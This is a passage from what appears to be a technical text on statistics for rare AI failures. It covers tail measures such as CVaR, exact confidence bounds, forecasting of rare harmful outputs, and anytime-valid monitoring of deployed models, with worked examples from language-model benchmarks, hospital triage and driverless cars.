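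The same arithmetic matters for language models, which can respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose every prompt in a test fails on 5% of attempts. The CVaR at 95% is 0.05 if the evaluator first averages the attempts for each prompt, but 1 if the evaluator treats each attempt as a separate case. Both calculations are correct, so readers can't interpret the number unless they know which one the evaluator used.

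### The worst cases, the worst failures and the worst group

CVaR as defined above takes its tail from all cases, including the successes. Some people instead take the worst share of the failures. The two can move in opposite directions:

| Change to the first-period record | Average of the worst 10% of failures | Average of the worst 1% of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 7.3 |
| All 80 mild failures disappear | 100 | 6.5 |
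| Every kind of failure doubles | 55 | 13.6 |

In the middle row, the system has improved, but the figure based on failures nearly doubles because there are fewer mild failures to dilute the catastrophic ones. In the bottom row, the system is twice as dangerous and the figure doesn't change. A tail taken over failures measures how severe failures are but not how often they happen, so it can't show whether a system is getting safer. Sometimes it is the only figure available, for example when incident reports come with no record of exposure.

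Severe failures may also be concentrated on particular people. The worst-group failure rate is the highest failure rate in any of a set of groups that the evaluator has defined:

worst-group rate = the maximum over groups *g* of (failures in *g*) / (cases in *g*).

The model in the earlier example that fails on 10% of rare inputs still has a worst-group rate of 10% when those inputs become more common, even though its overall failure rate can triple. The worst-group rate therefore describes the model well but is a poor measure of total harm. It also counts all failures equally unless the evaluator restricts it to severe ones.

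Zhai and colleagues point out that evaluators can't always define the groups or find out who belongs to them. CVaR at 99% offers partial protection. It is the average loss over the worst 1% of cases, so no group that makes up at least 1% of cases, however it is defined, can have a higher average loss. In the first-period record, no group of 100 or more patients had an average loss above 7.3, though smaller groups could have done much worse.

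### Ranking language models by the worst 5% of answers

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) apply CVaR to social harm in *SHARP*. They gave 11 language models the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects, many about race, gender, disability and religion. Three language-model judges gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 1 for bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability (roughly, whether the answer is factually sound). The judges were not told which model had written each answer.

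The method combines the judges' scores with a formula that gives more weight to the most severe judge. It then turns each of the four scores *h* into −log(1 − *h*) and adds the results. A score of 0.5 becomes 0.7, 0.9 becomes 2.3 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. The main result for each model is CVaR at 95%, the average over the 45 or so prompts on which it did worst.

| Model | Mean | CVaR at 95% | 95% interval for CVaR |
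|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 1.31–2.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 3.15–3.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 3.30–4.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 | 3.48–4.27 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.59 | 3.90 | 3.34–4.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 4.07–4.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 | 4.95–5.61 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 | 5.11–6.49 |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 | 5.28–6.88 |
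| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 | 6.65–9.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 6.89–10.17 |

The table in Abhishek and colleagues' paper gives little support to their claim that averages hide differences in the tail. The mean and CVaR rank the 11 models in the same order, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are adjacent and have overlapping intervals, swap places. The researchers cite gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat as a pair whose ranking reverses in the tail, but the two models come seventh and eighth on both measures. They also report more than twofold differences in the tail between models with similar averages, but every pair in the table with a twofold gap in CVaR has at least a 2.8-fold gap in the mean.

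The two columns are more informative together. The worst 5% of prompts account for more than half of the total score for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model, but about a fifth for Llama 3.1 405B. Claude's remaining problems are mostly in a few dozen prompts, which one person could read in an afternoon, while Llama's are spread across the whole set.

Breaking the tail down by type of harm also helps developers see what to fix in each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro have almost the same CVaR, but unreliable claims make up the largest share of Claude's (33%), while bias makes up the largest share of Gemini's (35%).

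These are still scores on a set of prompts that the researchers chose to be difficult. If such prompts make up 1% of a chatbot's use, the worst 5% of them are 0.05% of its use. Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge that a model can also get a low score by refusing to answer. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested.

### Comparisons that don't depend on exact weights

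Abhishek and colleagues say their scores are meaningful for ordering answers but are not calibrated amounts of harm. An average, however, depends on the distances between scores as well as their order. A scale with larger gaps between the highest scores would change both the mean and CVaR, and might change the ranking.

Economists use stochastic dominance to test whether the choice of severity weights affects which system ranks better. One system has first-order dominance over another if its exceedance curve is never higher and is lower somewhere. Anyone who prefers less severe failures should then prefer that system, however much worse they consider a catastrophic failure than a mild one. In the worked example, the first period dominates the second because its curve is the same at a loss of 1 and lower at 10 and 100. Replacing the weights 1, 10 and 100 with 1, 2 and 3 or with 1, 50 and 10,000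 therefore can't make the second period look better.

Second-order dominance is a weaker requirement that settles more comparisons. One system dominates another if its CVaR is no higher at every level α, from the average over all cases to the worst case alone. Anyone risk-averse should then prefer the dominant system. The result depends on the severity numbers, but the evaluator doesn't have to pick a single level such as 95% or 99%.

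Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) applied these ideas to language models in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*. Real curves often cross, so they measured how badly each model violated dominance over the others and ranked the models by that. They compared 12 models on 5,000 instructions, using eight automatic measures of quality. Flan-T5 came close to last under nearly every ordering they tried, but sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard score based on how often a model beats the others. A win rate doesn't measure the margin, so a model that usually wins narrowly and sometimes fails disastrously can still score well.

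In Nitsure and colleagues' second experiment, on toxic text, first-order and second-order rankings agreed with few exceptions, and the choice of what to score affected the rankings more. Falcon 40B ranked fourth of five models when they scored only the text each model added to a prompt, but second when they scored the prompt and the added text together. Which model ranked first also depended on whether the prompts were toxic.

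To combine several measures, Nitsure and colleagues convert each into a percentile among all the models' outputs. This makes measures in different units comparable, but it also imposes its own severity scale. In the worked example, a success and a mild failure would be 99 percentage points apart, while a mild failure and a catastrophic one would be less than one point apart. Percentiles preserve the order of outcomes but lose most of the difference in severity between a mild failure and a catastrophic one. They also note that the mean combined with the standard deviation can contradict second-order dominance, which is a reason to be cautious about borrowing the Sharpe ratio.

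### Who sets the severity weights?

Reporting an ordinary failure rate without a severity scale still involves a judgement about harm, and usually a bad one, because it gives every failure a weight of 1.

Many tests involve a similar choice about how to score systems that decline to answer. Suppose one model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, while another gets 5 wrong and leaves 25 to a person. If a blank counts as an error, the first model wins, with 20 errors to the second's 30. If the penalty for a blank is less than 0.6 of the penalty for a wrong answer, the second model wins. For a tool that gives medical advice, the penalty for a blank that sends the patient to a nurse should probably be much lower than that. A leaderboard that penalises blanks and wrong answers equally encourages developers to build models that guess confidently.

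In SHARP, Abhishek and colleagues set the weights themselves. For bias, the severity of what the model wrote counts for 65% of the base score and the number of kinds of bias for 35%. The researchers say that such numbers express "stakeholder risk preferences" and that other people could reasonably choose differently, so they leave the weights adjustable.

They did not test whether the ranking survives a change in those weights, but they did test several other choices. Removing either the Claude or the Gemini judge reversed the order of 3 of the 55 pairs of models, and removing the GPT judge reversed none. Moving the tail cutoff from 95% to 90% or 97.5% reversed one pair. Replacing the combined score with the worst single type of harm reversed about four. The broad order therefore looks fairly stable, though a different view of what counts as serious bias could shift it in ways these checks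 would not detect.

Choosing a tail measure also means choosing how to weight errors. In the triage comparison, the language model has the lower expected loss only if *w*, the weight of a strict under-triage relative to an ordinary error, is above roughly 36. It has the lower CVaR at 99% for any *w* above 1. With *w* at 10, XGBoost is better by 0.39 to 0.47 on expected loss, while the language model is better by 6.9 to 9.6 on CVaR. CVaR at 99% counts only the worst 1% of cases, so here it leaves out nearly all of the ordinary errors. A vendor could truthfully call either model safer by choosing the measure, without changing the weights.

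Developers know most about how a system fails, but they have a commercial interest in how failures are weighted and are rarely harmed by them. The people who are affected disagree about which failures matter most. A parent cares most about the missed emergency, while the head of a crowded department also has to worry about the language model's false alarms, which take up beds and staff. Fixing the weights for each type of failure before anyone sees the results stops people from choosing them to suit a product, but the weights may still be wrong.

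If a report gives the number of failures in each severity class alongside any single score, each of these people can apply their own weights. They can also work out the weight at which the ranking reverses and judge whether it is plausible. If every clinician in the department thinks a missed emergency is at least 100 times as bad as an ordinary error, they can choose the language model without agreeing on the exact figure. If their answers run from 10 to 100, that range includes the break-even point of 36, and they need to settle the disagreement before they can use the data to choose a model.

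## How much data does a claim about rare failures need?

A test without a single failure rules out only failure rates above roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. Claims about the severity of the worst failures need much more data, because they usually depend on a handful of cases. The doubling in the worked example, from 5 catastrophic failures in 10,000 cases to 10 in the next 10,000, could be chance. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, 10 or more of the 15 failures would fall in the second period about 15% of the time.

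### What a clean record can show

Suppose a system fails on each case with probability *p*, and the cases are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on another. The chance of getting through *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The evaluator looks for the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

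*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

After 10,000 cases without a failure, a system's true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. If the rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of cases. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The 95% means the method gives a bound at or above the true failure rate in at least 95% of tests, not that this particular system has a 95% chance of being safe. The rule also assumes the evaluator chose the number of cases in advance, so someone who checks live data every day needs a different kind of bound.

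Even a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300 failures a day for a service that handles a million cases daily. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does this multiplication for language models under three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, while the broadest also counts failures to refuse and gibberish.

### Exact intervals for small counts

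If a few failures do occur, the same reasoning still works. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing *k* failures or fewer drops to 5%:

Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* cases fail. With *k* = 0 this reduces to the equation above. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% for error in each direction, so its upper end is a little higher. This is the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. For 10,000 cases it gives:

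| Failures seen | Upper bound per 10,000 (95%, one-sided) | Interval per 10,000 (95%, two-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0–3.7 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.03–5.6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 0.2–7.2 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 1.6–11.7 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 4.8–18.4 |

The usual shortcut, which takes the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root, is inaccurate for small counts. For 5 failures it gives an interval of 0.6 to 9.4, which is too low at both ends. For zero failures it gives an interval of zero width, which would wrongly mean that the test had proved the system never fails.

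*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact bound to decide whether an AI agent is fit for a particular job. The main example of READY, a framework from Scale AI, is an audit of hospital records. The agent answers a question about a patient, and a human reviews the cases in which it expresses low confidence. In one comparison, GPT-5.4 with a reviewer was 73.1% reliable on 375 held-out cases, above the target of 71%, but it did not qualify because its lower bound was 69.3%.

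That bound covers only the agent's part of the work. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers resolve 90% of the cases they receive. When they assumed 80% instead, the average share of cases that needed review, over all the agents and targets they tried, rose from 53.0% to 76.3%. More audits by the agent would not reduce the uncertainty about how many cases reviewers resolve, which would have to be measured separately.

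### How far would a driverless car have to drive?

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to automated driving. They calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

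That figure is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. After one death, the exact bound requires about 435 million miles. Even cars with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, so a death along the way would be weak evidence that they were worse than people.

The calculation assumes that every mile is equally risky and independent of the others, that the test miles resemble the driving the cars will eventually do, and that the software stays much the same for 12 years. None of these assumptions is very realistic. For example, cars tested mainly on easy roads could build up a long clean record that would be little evidence of their safety on icy roads.

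The human benchmark is uncertain too. Kalra and Paddock treat 1.09 as a known figure, though they note that it comes from one year and that the rate was 1.73 in 1994. The 1.09 figure also includes motorcyclists, whose death rate is about 20 times the average. Leaving them out would lower the human rate and so increase the miles required.

More ambitious claims need far more driving. Estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a fleet would need about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of demonstrating it, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If they were only 5% safer, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles.

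Less severe events take much less data to measure. Kalra and Paddock's minimum is 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. But a low crash rate supports a claim about deaths only if crashes in automated cars are about as likely to be fatal as crashes in other cars, which needs separate evidence. Readers can apply the same arithmetic to operators' published driving records.

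### Tail averages rest on even fewer cases

Unlike a failure rate, which uses every case, conditional value at risk (CVaR) uses only the worst ones, so at 99.9% a test of 10,000 cases leaves ten observations. In the first period of the worked example, the CVaR of 55 came from five catastrophic failures and five serious ones.

Each extra catastrophic failure replaces a loss of 10 in the tail with a loss of 100, which raises CVaR, the average loss in the tail, by 9. With an expected count of 5, the number of catastrophic failures typically varies by about √5, or 2.2, from one sample to the next, so CVaR varies by about 20, or 37%. The total number of failures, 100, varies by about 10, so the failure rate varies by only 10%.

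A severe failure missing from the sample can matter more than all of this. Suppose the system also has a fault that occurs once in 20,000 cases and causes a loss of 10,000. The true CVaR at 99.9% would then be about 555. But 61% of tests with 10,000 cases would contain no instance of the fault, and most of those tests would give estimates close to 55.

The rule of three can put an upper bound on CVaR only if the loss from a single failure has a limit. If that limit is 100 and a system has no failures in 10,000 cases, the rule's upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. CVaR at 99.9% is the average loss over the worst 10 in every 10,000 cases, so it could still be as high as 30.

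### The bootstrap bound in READY

Chatrath and colleagues offer a CVaR test for jobs in which some failures are much worse than others. It relies on the bootstrap, which treats the sample as a stand-in for the whole population. They draw a new set of the same size from the held-out cases with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. They calculate CVaR for the new set and repeat the process many times. They use a high percentile of the results, such as the 95th, as the upper bound, and the agent passes only if that bound is within a fixed tolerance.

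The estimated CVaR for the first-period record is 55, and its 95% upper bootstrap bound is about 91. An agent with a tolerance of 60 would fail on that bound, even though its measured CVaR was within the tolerance.

Even 91 is slightly optimistic. The exact interval for five catastrophic failures extends to a rate of 10.5 in 10,000, which would fill the entire tail and put CVaR at 100. The bootstrap cannot give a useful bound when the record contains no failures. It only resamples observed outcomes, so every resample is also free of failures and the bound is 0. The rule of three gives a bound of 30 if the largest possible loss is 100.

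Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that estimates are weak when the tail contains few observations. They require the evaluator to report how many observations effectively contribute to the tail. If the bound is too imprecise, the verdict is "insufficient evidence", and the evaluator may not relax the tolerance to get a pass. This rule is right, but it sets no minimum number of tail cases, so evaluators still have to decide how many are enough. The 375 held-out audits in the paper's example would leave fewer than four cases in the worst 1%.

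They also require the evaluator to fix the loss scale, the tail level, the tolerance and the confidence level before looking at the held-out results. If each of ten unrelated settings has a 5% chance of passing a system that should fail, someone who can choose among them afterwards has a 40% chance of finding a pass. For the same reason, anyone who changes the rules for human review after seeing the results needs a new set of cases.

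### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Some failures are so rare that any test of practical size would probably miss them. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in use would contain about a hundred. Testers can search for dangerous prompts, but Eshra and colleagues point out that searching changes the mix of prompts, so the results don't show how likely failure is in ordinary use.

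Extrapolation uses moderately bad results to predict extreme ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a language model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that got a safe answer may still have a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting a dangerous one. They call that chance *p* the query's elicitation probability and convert it into a score:

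ψ = −ln(−ln *p*).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. They then extend it to the point where S equals 1/*n*, which gives a forecast for the worst of *n* queries.

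For example, suppose the worst 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−4, and the worst 0.1% have at least 10^−3. Going ten times further into the tail has shrunk the size of the exponent from 4 to 3, which multiplies it by ¾. The line implies the same factor for every further tenfold step. The forecast is therefore 10^−2.25, or 0.56%, for the worst of 10,000 queries, and 10^−1.69, or 2.1%, for the worst of 100,000.

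To test the method, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and put them to four Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the tail.

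They also report that 72% of the forecasts from the tail were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A developer can't tell beforehand which of these two groups its own forecast falls into.

Most of these tests tracked the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because computing it takes little work. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled many answers to each query and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, which is encouraging because this measure is closer to what a developer wants to know.

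Small risks add up across queries, so the total risk can be high even when the worst single query looks safe. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 queries.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts for unseen queries. It used 309 requests with 25 paraphrases each, and put 30% of the 7,725 queries in the evaluation set and 70% in the deployment set. This is an easier test because the deployment set is little more than twice as large as the evaluation set. If the split was random, the test was also easier because nearly every request had paraphrases in both sets.

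Forecasting has proved harder with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method of Jones and colleagues to user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In an example they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others, about eight times as many, was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues had generated all their queries about a given substance with one instruction to a model, so those queries were probably more alike than real users' prompts.

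Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to three causes. The ten highest scores vary by chance, the true tail may curve away from the line, and the test may lack a rare kind of input that turns up in use. A better forecasting formula can't fix the third if common inputs carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its tail follows the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But the training needs a large and varied set of inputs, so someone still has to collect the rare ones.

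### When failures come in clusters

Each of these methods can be badly overconfident if failures occur together. In the test of ChatGPT Health, the tool gave none of 128 responses to textbook emergencies too low an urgency. The rule of three puts the upper bound at 2.3%. But those responses came from only four emergencies. If the tool treats every version of the same emergency alike, there are really four observations, and the bound becomes

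1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 53%.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, since responses to one emergency can differ, but 128 is clearly the wrong number to use.

Chatrath and colleagues therefore keep repeated runs of the same task together when they resample. If cases share a patient, customer or site, they resample whole patients, customers or sites. This can change the result a great deal. Suppose all five catastrophic failures in the worked example happened during one server outage. Over a third of the bootstrap samples would leave that outage out and give a 99.9% CVaR of 10. About a quarter would include it at least twice and give 100. No calculation could get a precise tail average from this record because it would contain only one catastrophic event.

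Similarly, a faulty software update can reach every car in a fleet on the same night, and miles driven without failures before the update are weak evidence about the risk after it. When evaluators extrapolate from the ten highest scores, those scores may all come from different wordings of one dangerous request, so the fitted line is based on much less evidence than it seems to be.

### When the mix of inputs changes

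All the bounds so far apply to the mix of inputs in the test. If the mix changes but the right answers don't, an evaluator can sometimes correct for this by reweighting, which means giving each type of input its new share of use:

new failure rate = Σ over types *g* of (share of *g* in use) × (failure rate on *g* in the test).

The correction needs enough test cases of every type. Suppose a system has no failures in 10,000 test cases. The table gives the highest failure rate in use that is still possible at 95% confidence, in failures per 10,000 cases, for three ways of choosing the test cases.

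| Test cases, with no failures | Rare inputs are 1% of use | Rare inputs are 5% of use |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 common, 100 rare | 3 | 15 |
| 5,000 common, 5,000 rare | 6 | 6 |
| 10,000 common, none rare | 103 | 503 |

With only 100 rare cases in the test, the failure rate on rare inputs could be almost 3%, and that rate adds five times as much to the overall failure rate when those inputs are five times as common. Testing equal numbers of each type doubles the bound for the original mix but gives much better protection if the mix changes. In the bottom row, the system could fail on every rare input, and reweighting can't help because the formula needs a measured failure rate for rare inputs, which this test doesn't provide.

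Importance sampling means testing more of the risky inputs and then reducing their weight in the estimate. It gives the evaluator more failures to count, but Schwarzer and Niekum warn that provoking many severe failures may itself be dangerous. For example, evaluators shouldn't let an agent make a thousand bad payments from real accounts just to estimate how often it makes them.

Tail averages are especially sensitive to the mix of inputs. If all five catastrophic failures in the worked example came from rare inputs, and those inputs became five times as common, catastrophic failures would make up all of the worst 0.1%, and CVaR would rise from 55 to 100. Reweighting could predict that rise, but the prediction would be based on only five failures. Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that test queries and later queries come from the same source. That would quickly become untrue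 if attackers changed their prompts in response to the model's refusals.

Reweighting also assumes that the failure rate within each type stays the same, so it can't correct for concept shift. After a guideline changes, a hospital has to judge the old test cases again before it can calculate a bound.

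## How can a rise in the failure rate be detected during operation?

An operator can reliably detect a rise in the failure rate if someone records the outcomes of at least some cases and the alarm rule accounts for repeated checking. Such rules can limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of a system, however often staff look at the data. The tradeoff is slower detection, with the longest delays when failures are rare or the system has performed well for a long time. Without recorded outcomes, a monitor can show that inputs or outputs have changed, but not how many outputs are wrong.

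### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose a hospital checks every month whether its triage model has got worse, using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the model never changes and each test uses new cases, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^12 = 46% after a year and 71% after two.

Pooling all the cases since deployment slows the build-up of false alarms but doesn't stop it. Successive tests then share most of their data, but chance fluctuations continue, and an ordinary test repeated indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated outcomes with a true average of 0.6 and calculated a standard lower bound that should exceed the true average no more than 10% of the time. The bound met that limit when they checked it once, at a sample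 size fixed in advance. When they recalculated it as outcomes arrived, the share of runs in which it had exceeded the true average at least once soon passed 10%.

One correction divides the 10% among the checks, giving half to the first, a quarter to the second, and so on. The twentieth check then gets only about one in ten million, which makes its bound too loose to be useful. More gradual divisions work better, but they still waste evidence because they ignore the overlap between tests. Podkopaev and Ramdas ran a check after every 25 cases and found that a bound designed for continuous checking was tighter than the corrected bounds at every sample size they tried.

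### Supervised risk monitoring

The usual name for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method is supervised risk monitoring, because it needs the true outcomes. The operator first chooses a loss between 0 and 1 for each kind of outcome, a tolerance ε for how much worse the system may get, and a limit δ on the chance of a false alarm. The method then has three steps:

1. Before deployment, estimate the nominal risk (the average loss under the conditions in which the system was approved) from a set of test cases. Add a margin to get an upper bound, *U*. The margin must be large enough that *U* falls below the true nominal risk with a probability of at most δ/2.
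2. During use, estimate the running risk, which is the average loss over all periods since deployment: (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₜ) / *t*. Subtract a margin to get a lower bound, *B*ₜ. This bound must be anytime-valid, meaning that the chance of it ever exceeding the running risk, at any time *t*, is at most δ/2.
3. Raise an alarm as soon as *B*ₜ > *U* + ε.

If the running risk never exceeds the nominal risk by more than ε, an alarm can occur only if one of the two bounds is wrong, which has a probability of at most δ over the system's whole life. The guarantee holds for any distribution shift, including gradual drift, but it assumes that cases are independent.

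One way to construct an anytime-valid bound uses a hypothetical gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and doubts that the failure rate is as low as *m*. Before each case, the gambler bets on a failure at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly *m*. If the rate is *m* or lower, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/δ units is at most δ. Reaching 40 units therefore rules out *m* with a 2.5% risk of error, no matter how many cases it took. The lower bound is the smallest *m* that such bets have not ruled out.

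This version assumes that every case has the same failure rate. When the rate can change, Podkopaev and Ramdas use another anytime-valid bound on its running average, with a margin that depends on how much the losses vary. In one simulation, they made one class of input more common by 10 percentage points every 200 cases, and the test consistently detected the resulting harm.

### Rare failures and large losses

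A simple way to set the margin in the first step is Hoeffding's inequality:

margin = √(ln(1/δ₀) / (2*n*)),

where *n* is the number of test cases and δ₀ is the error allowance for this bound. With 10,000 cases and an allowance of 2.5%, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. If the system failed on 10 of those cases, its measured failure rate is 0.1% but *U* is almost 1.5%. Failures could become ten times as common without ever triggering an alarm. Reducing the margin to 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.8 million test cases.

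Hoeffding's margin is so wide because it depends only on the range of the loss, which makes it the same for a failure rate of 0.1% as for one of 50%. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that tighten when losses vary little. For simple counts of failures, the exact binomial interval works well. With 10 failures in 10,000 cases, it gives an upper bound of 0.184%.

Suppose the true rate is 0.5% from the first day of use and the tolerance is zero. A gambler who tests *m* = 0.184% and correctly guesses the new rate multiplies the money by 2.7 at each failure and loses 0.3% of it at each success. On average, the money reaches 40 units after about 2,000 cases, including about 10 failures. A department with 40 visits a day would wait about seven weeks for the alarm. With Hoeffding's margin, the alarm would probably never come, because 0.5% is well below 1.5%.

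Even the exact bound may be too loose for the most severe failures. In the worked example, the bound for the 5 catastrophic failures is 11.7 in 10,000, so a sustained doubling of their rate would still be within the range consistent with the original test. Only a larger test before deployment could fix this, because more data from live use can't make the nominal risk more certain.

Monitoring a severity-weighted loss also requires the loss to have a known maximum. Otherwise, one kind of case that nobody has yet seen could change the true average by any amount. With a maximum of 100, as in the worked example, Hoeffding's margin for 10,000 cases is 1.36 units of loss, almost 19 times the expected loss of 0.073. A practical alternative is to run a separate monitor for each severity class, dividing the false-alarm allowance among them, so that a fall in mild failures can't hide a rise in severe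 ones.

### A good record can delay the alarm

The running risk gives old and new periods equal weight, so it rises slowly when failures increase after a long good record. If a system fails on 1% of cases for 90 periods and on 5% for the next 10, its running failure rate is only 1.4%. With a nominal rate of 1% and a tolerance of 1 percentage point, the alarm threshold is 2%, so this increase doesn't trigger an alarm even if the operator knows every rate exactly.

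If the failure rate rises by *d* after *g* good periods, the running rate passes the tolerance only after

*g* × ε / (*d* − ε)

bad periods. Here that is 90 × 1 / (4 − 1) = 30 periods. After 900 good periods it would be 300. The monitor is therefore least sensitive for the systems that people have trusted longest. An operator can restart the average every year, but each restart needs its own share of the false-alarm allowance.

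Control charts, which factories have used since the 1920s, handle this problem differently. One type, the cumulative sum chart, works like the gambler's account, except that the balance resets to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Without that reset, the gambler in the last example would have less than a billionth of a unit after 10,000 cases at a 0.1% failure rate. If the rate then rose to 0.5%, reaching 40 units would take about 13,800 more cases. With the reset, earlier good cases can't delay the alarm.

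Because the chart keeps resetting, it will eventually raise a false alarm, so the operator can guarantee only the average time between false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe the same idea as starting a new test at every case, and cite a 1971 result by Lorden that gives an average of at least 1/δ cases before a false alarm. To guarantee an average of at least 100,000 cases, the alarm must not sound until the balance reaches 100,000 units.

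A recent-window test is simpler still. For example, staff could count failures in each block of 1,000 cases and raise an alarm if a block has six or more. The table compares the three approaches when the failure rate rises to 0.5% and the highest acceptable rate is 0.184%.

| Method | Average delay if the rise comes at the start | Average delay after 10,000 good cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
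| Bets without a reset, alarm at 40 units | 2,000 cases | 13,800 cases | At most a 2.5% chance of ever having one |
| Cumulative sum chart, alarm at 100,000 units | 6,200 cases | 6,200 cases or fewer | At least 100,000 cases apart on average |
| Blocks of 1,000, alarm at six failures | 2,600 cases | 2,600 cases | About 87,000 cases apart on average |

The chart's guarantee is conservative, so an operator who can simulate the system's failures will usually find that a lower threshold is enough, which shortens the detection delay.

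Both the chart and the blocks depend on a guess about the size of the rise. If the rate rises only to 0.25%, about 4% of blocks contain six failures, and the average delay grows to 24,000 cases. The chart would usually raise no alarm either, because its bets lose on average at any rate below about 0.32%. A hospital could reasonably run a fast method for sudden faults alongside a running average for persistent ones, as long as it counts the false alarms from both.

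### When only a few outcomes are available

Outcomes often cost money, because a clinician or other expert has to judge each case. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, supplement a few expert judgements with many from a machine. Their estimate of the failure rate in each period is

machine-judged rate on unchecked cases + (true rate − machine-judged rate, both on checked cases).

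Suppose a second model labels 4% of a triage tool's 1,500 unchecked cases as failures. It labels 5% of 100 other cases as failures, but clinicians find that 6% are. The second model therefore underestimates the failure rate by about one percentage point, and the corrected estimate for the unchecked cases is 4 + (6 − 5) = 5%.

The correction makes the estimate right on average, even if the machine's judgements are poor, as long as the checked cases are a random sample of current use. If clinicians check only cases that led to complaints, the correction will be wrong. Zhang and colleagues also multiply both machine-judged rates by a weight set from earlier periods. The weight falls towards zero when the machine's judgements don't match the experts', and the method then becomes ordinary supervised monitoring.

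Tests of the method used one true label and 15 machine labels at each time step. The false-alarm allowance was usually 25%, much higher than most hospitals would accept, and a stricter limit would lengthen the detection delays.

In the image test, a small network classified increasingly noisy pictures while a larger network supplied the machine labels. The running risk passed the allowed limit at step 600. Supervised monitoring raised an alarm at around step 800 and the prediction-powered method at around step 760. When the monitored network supplied its own labels and the loss took that network's confidence into account, supervised monitoring raised an alarm at about step 790 and the prediction-powered method at about step 760.

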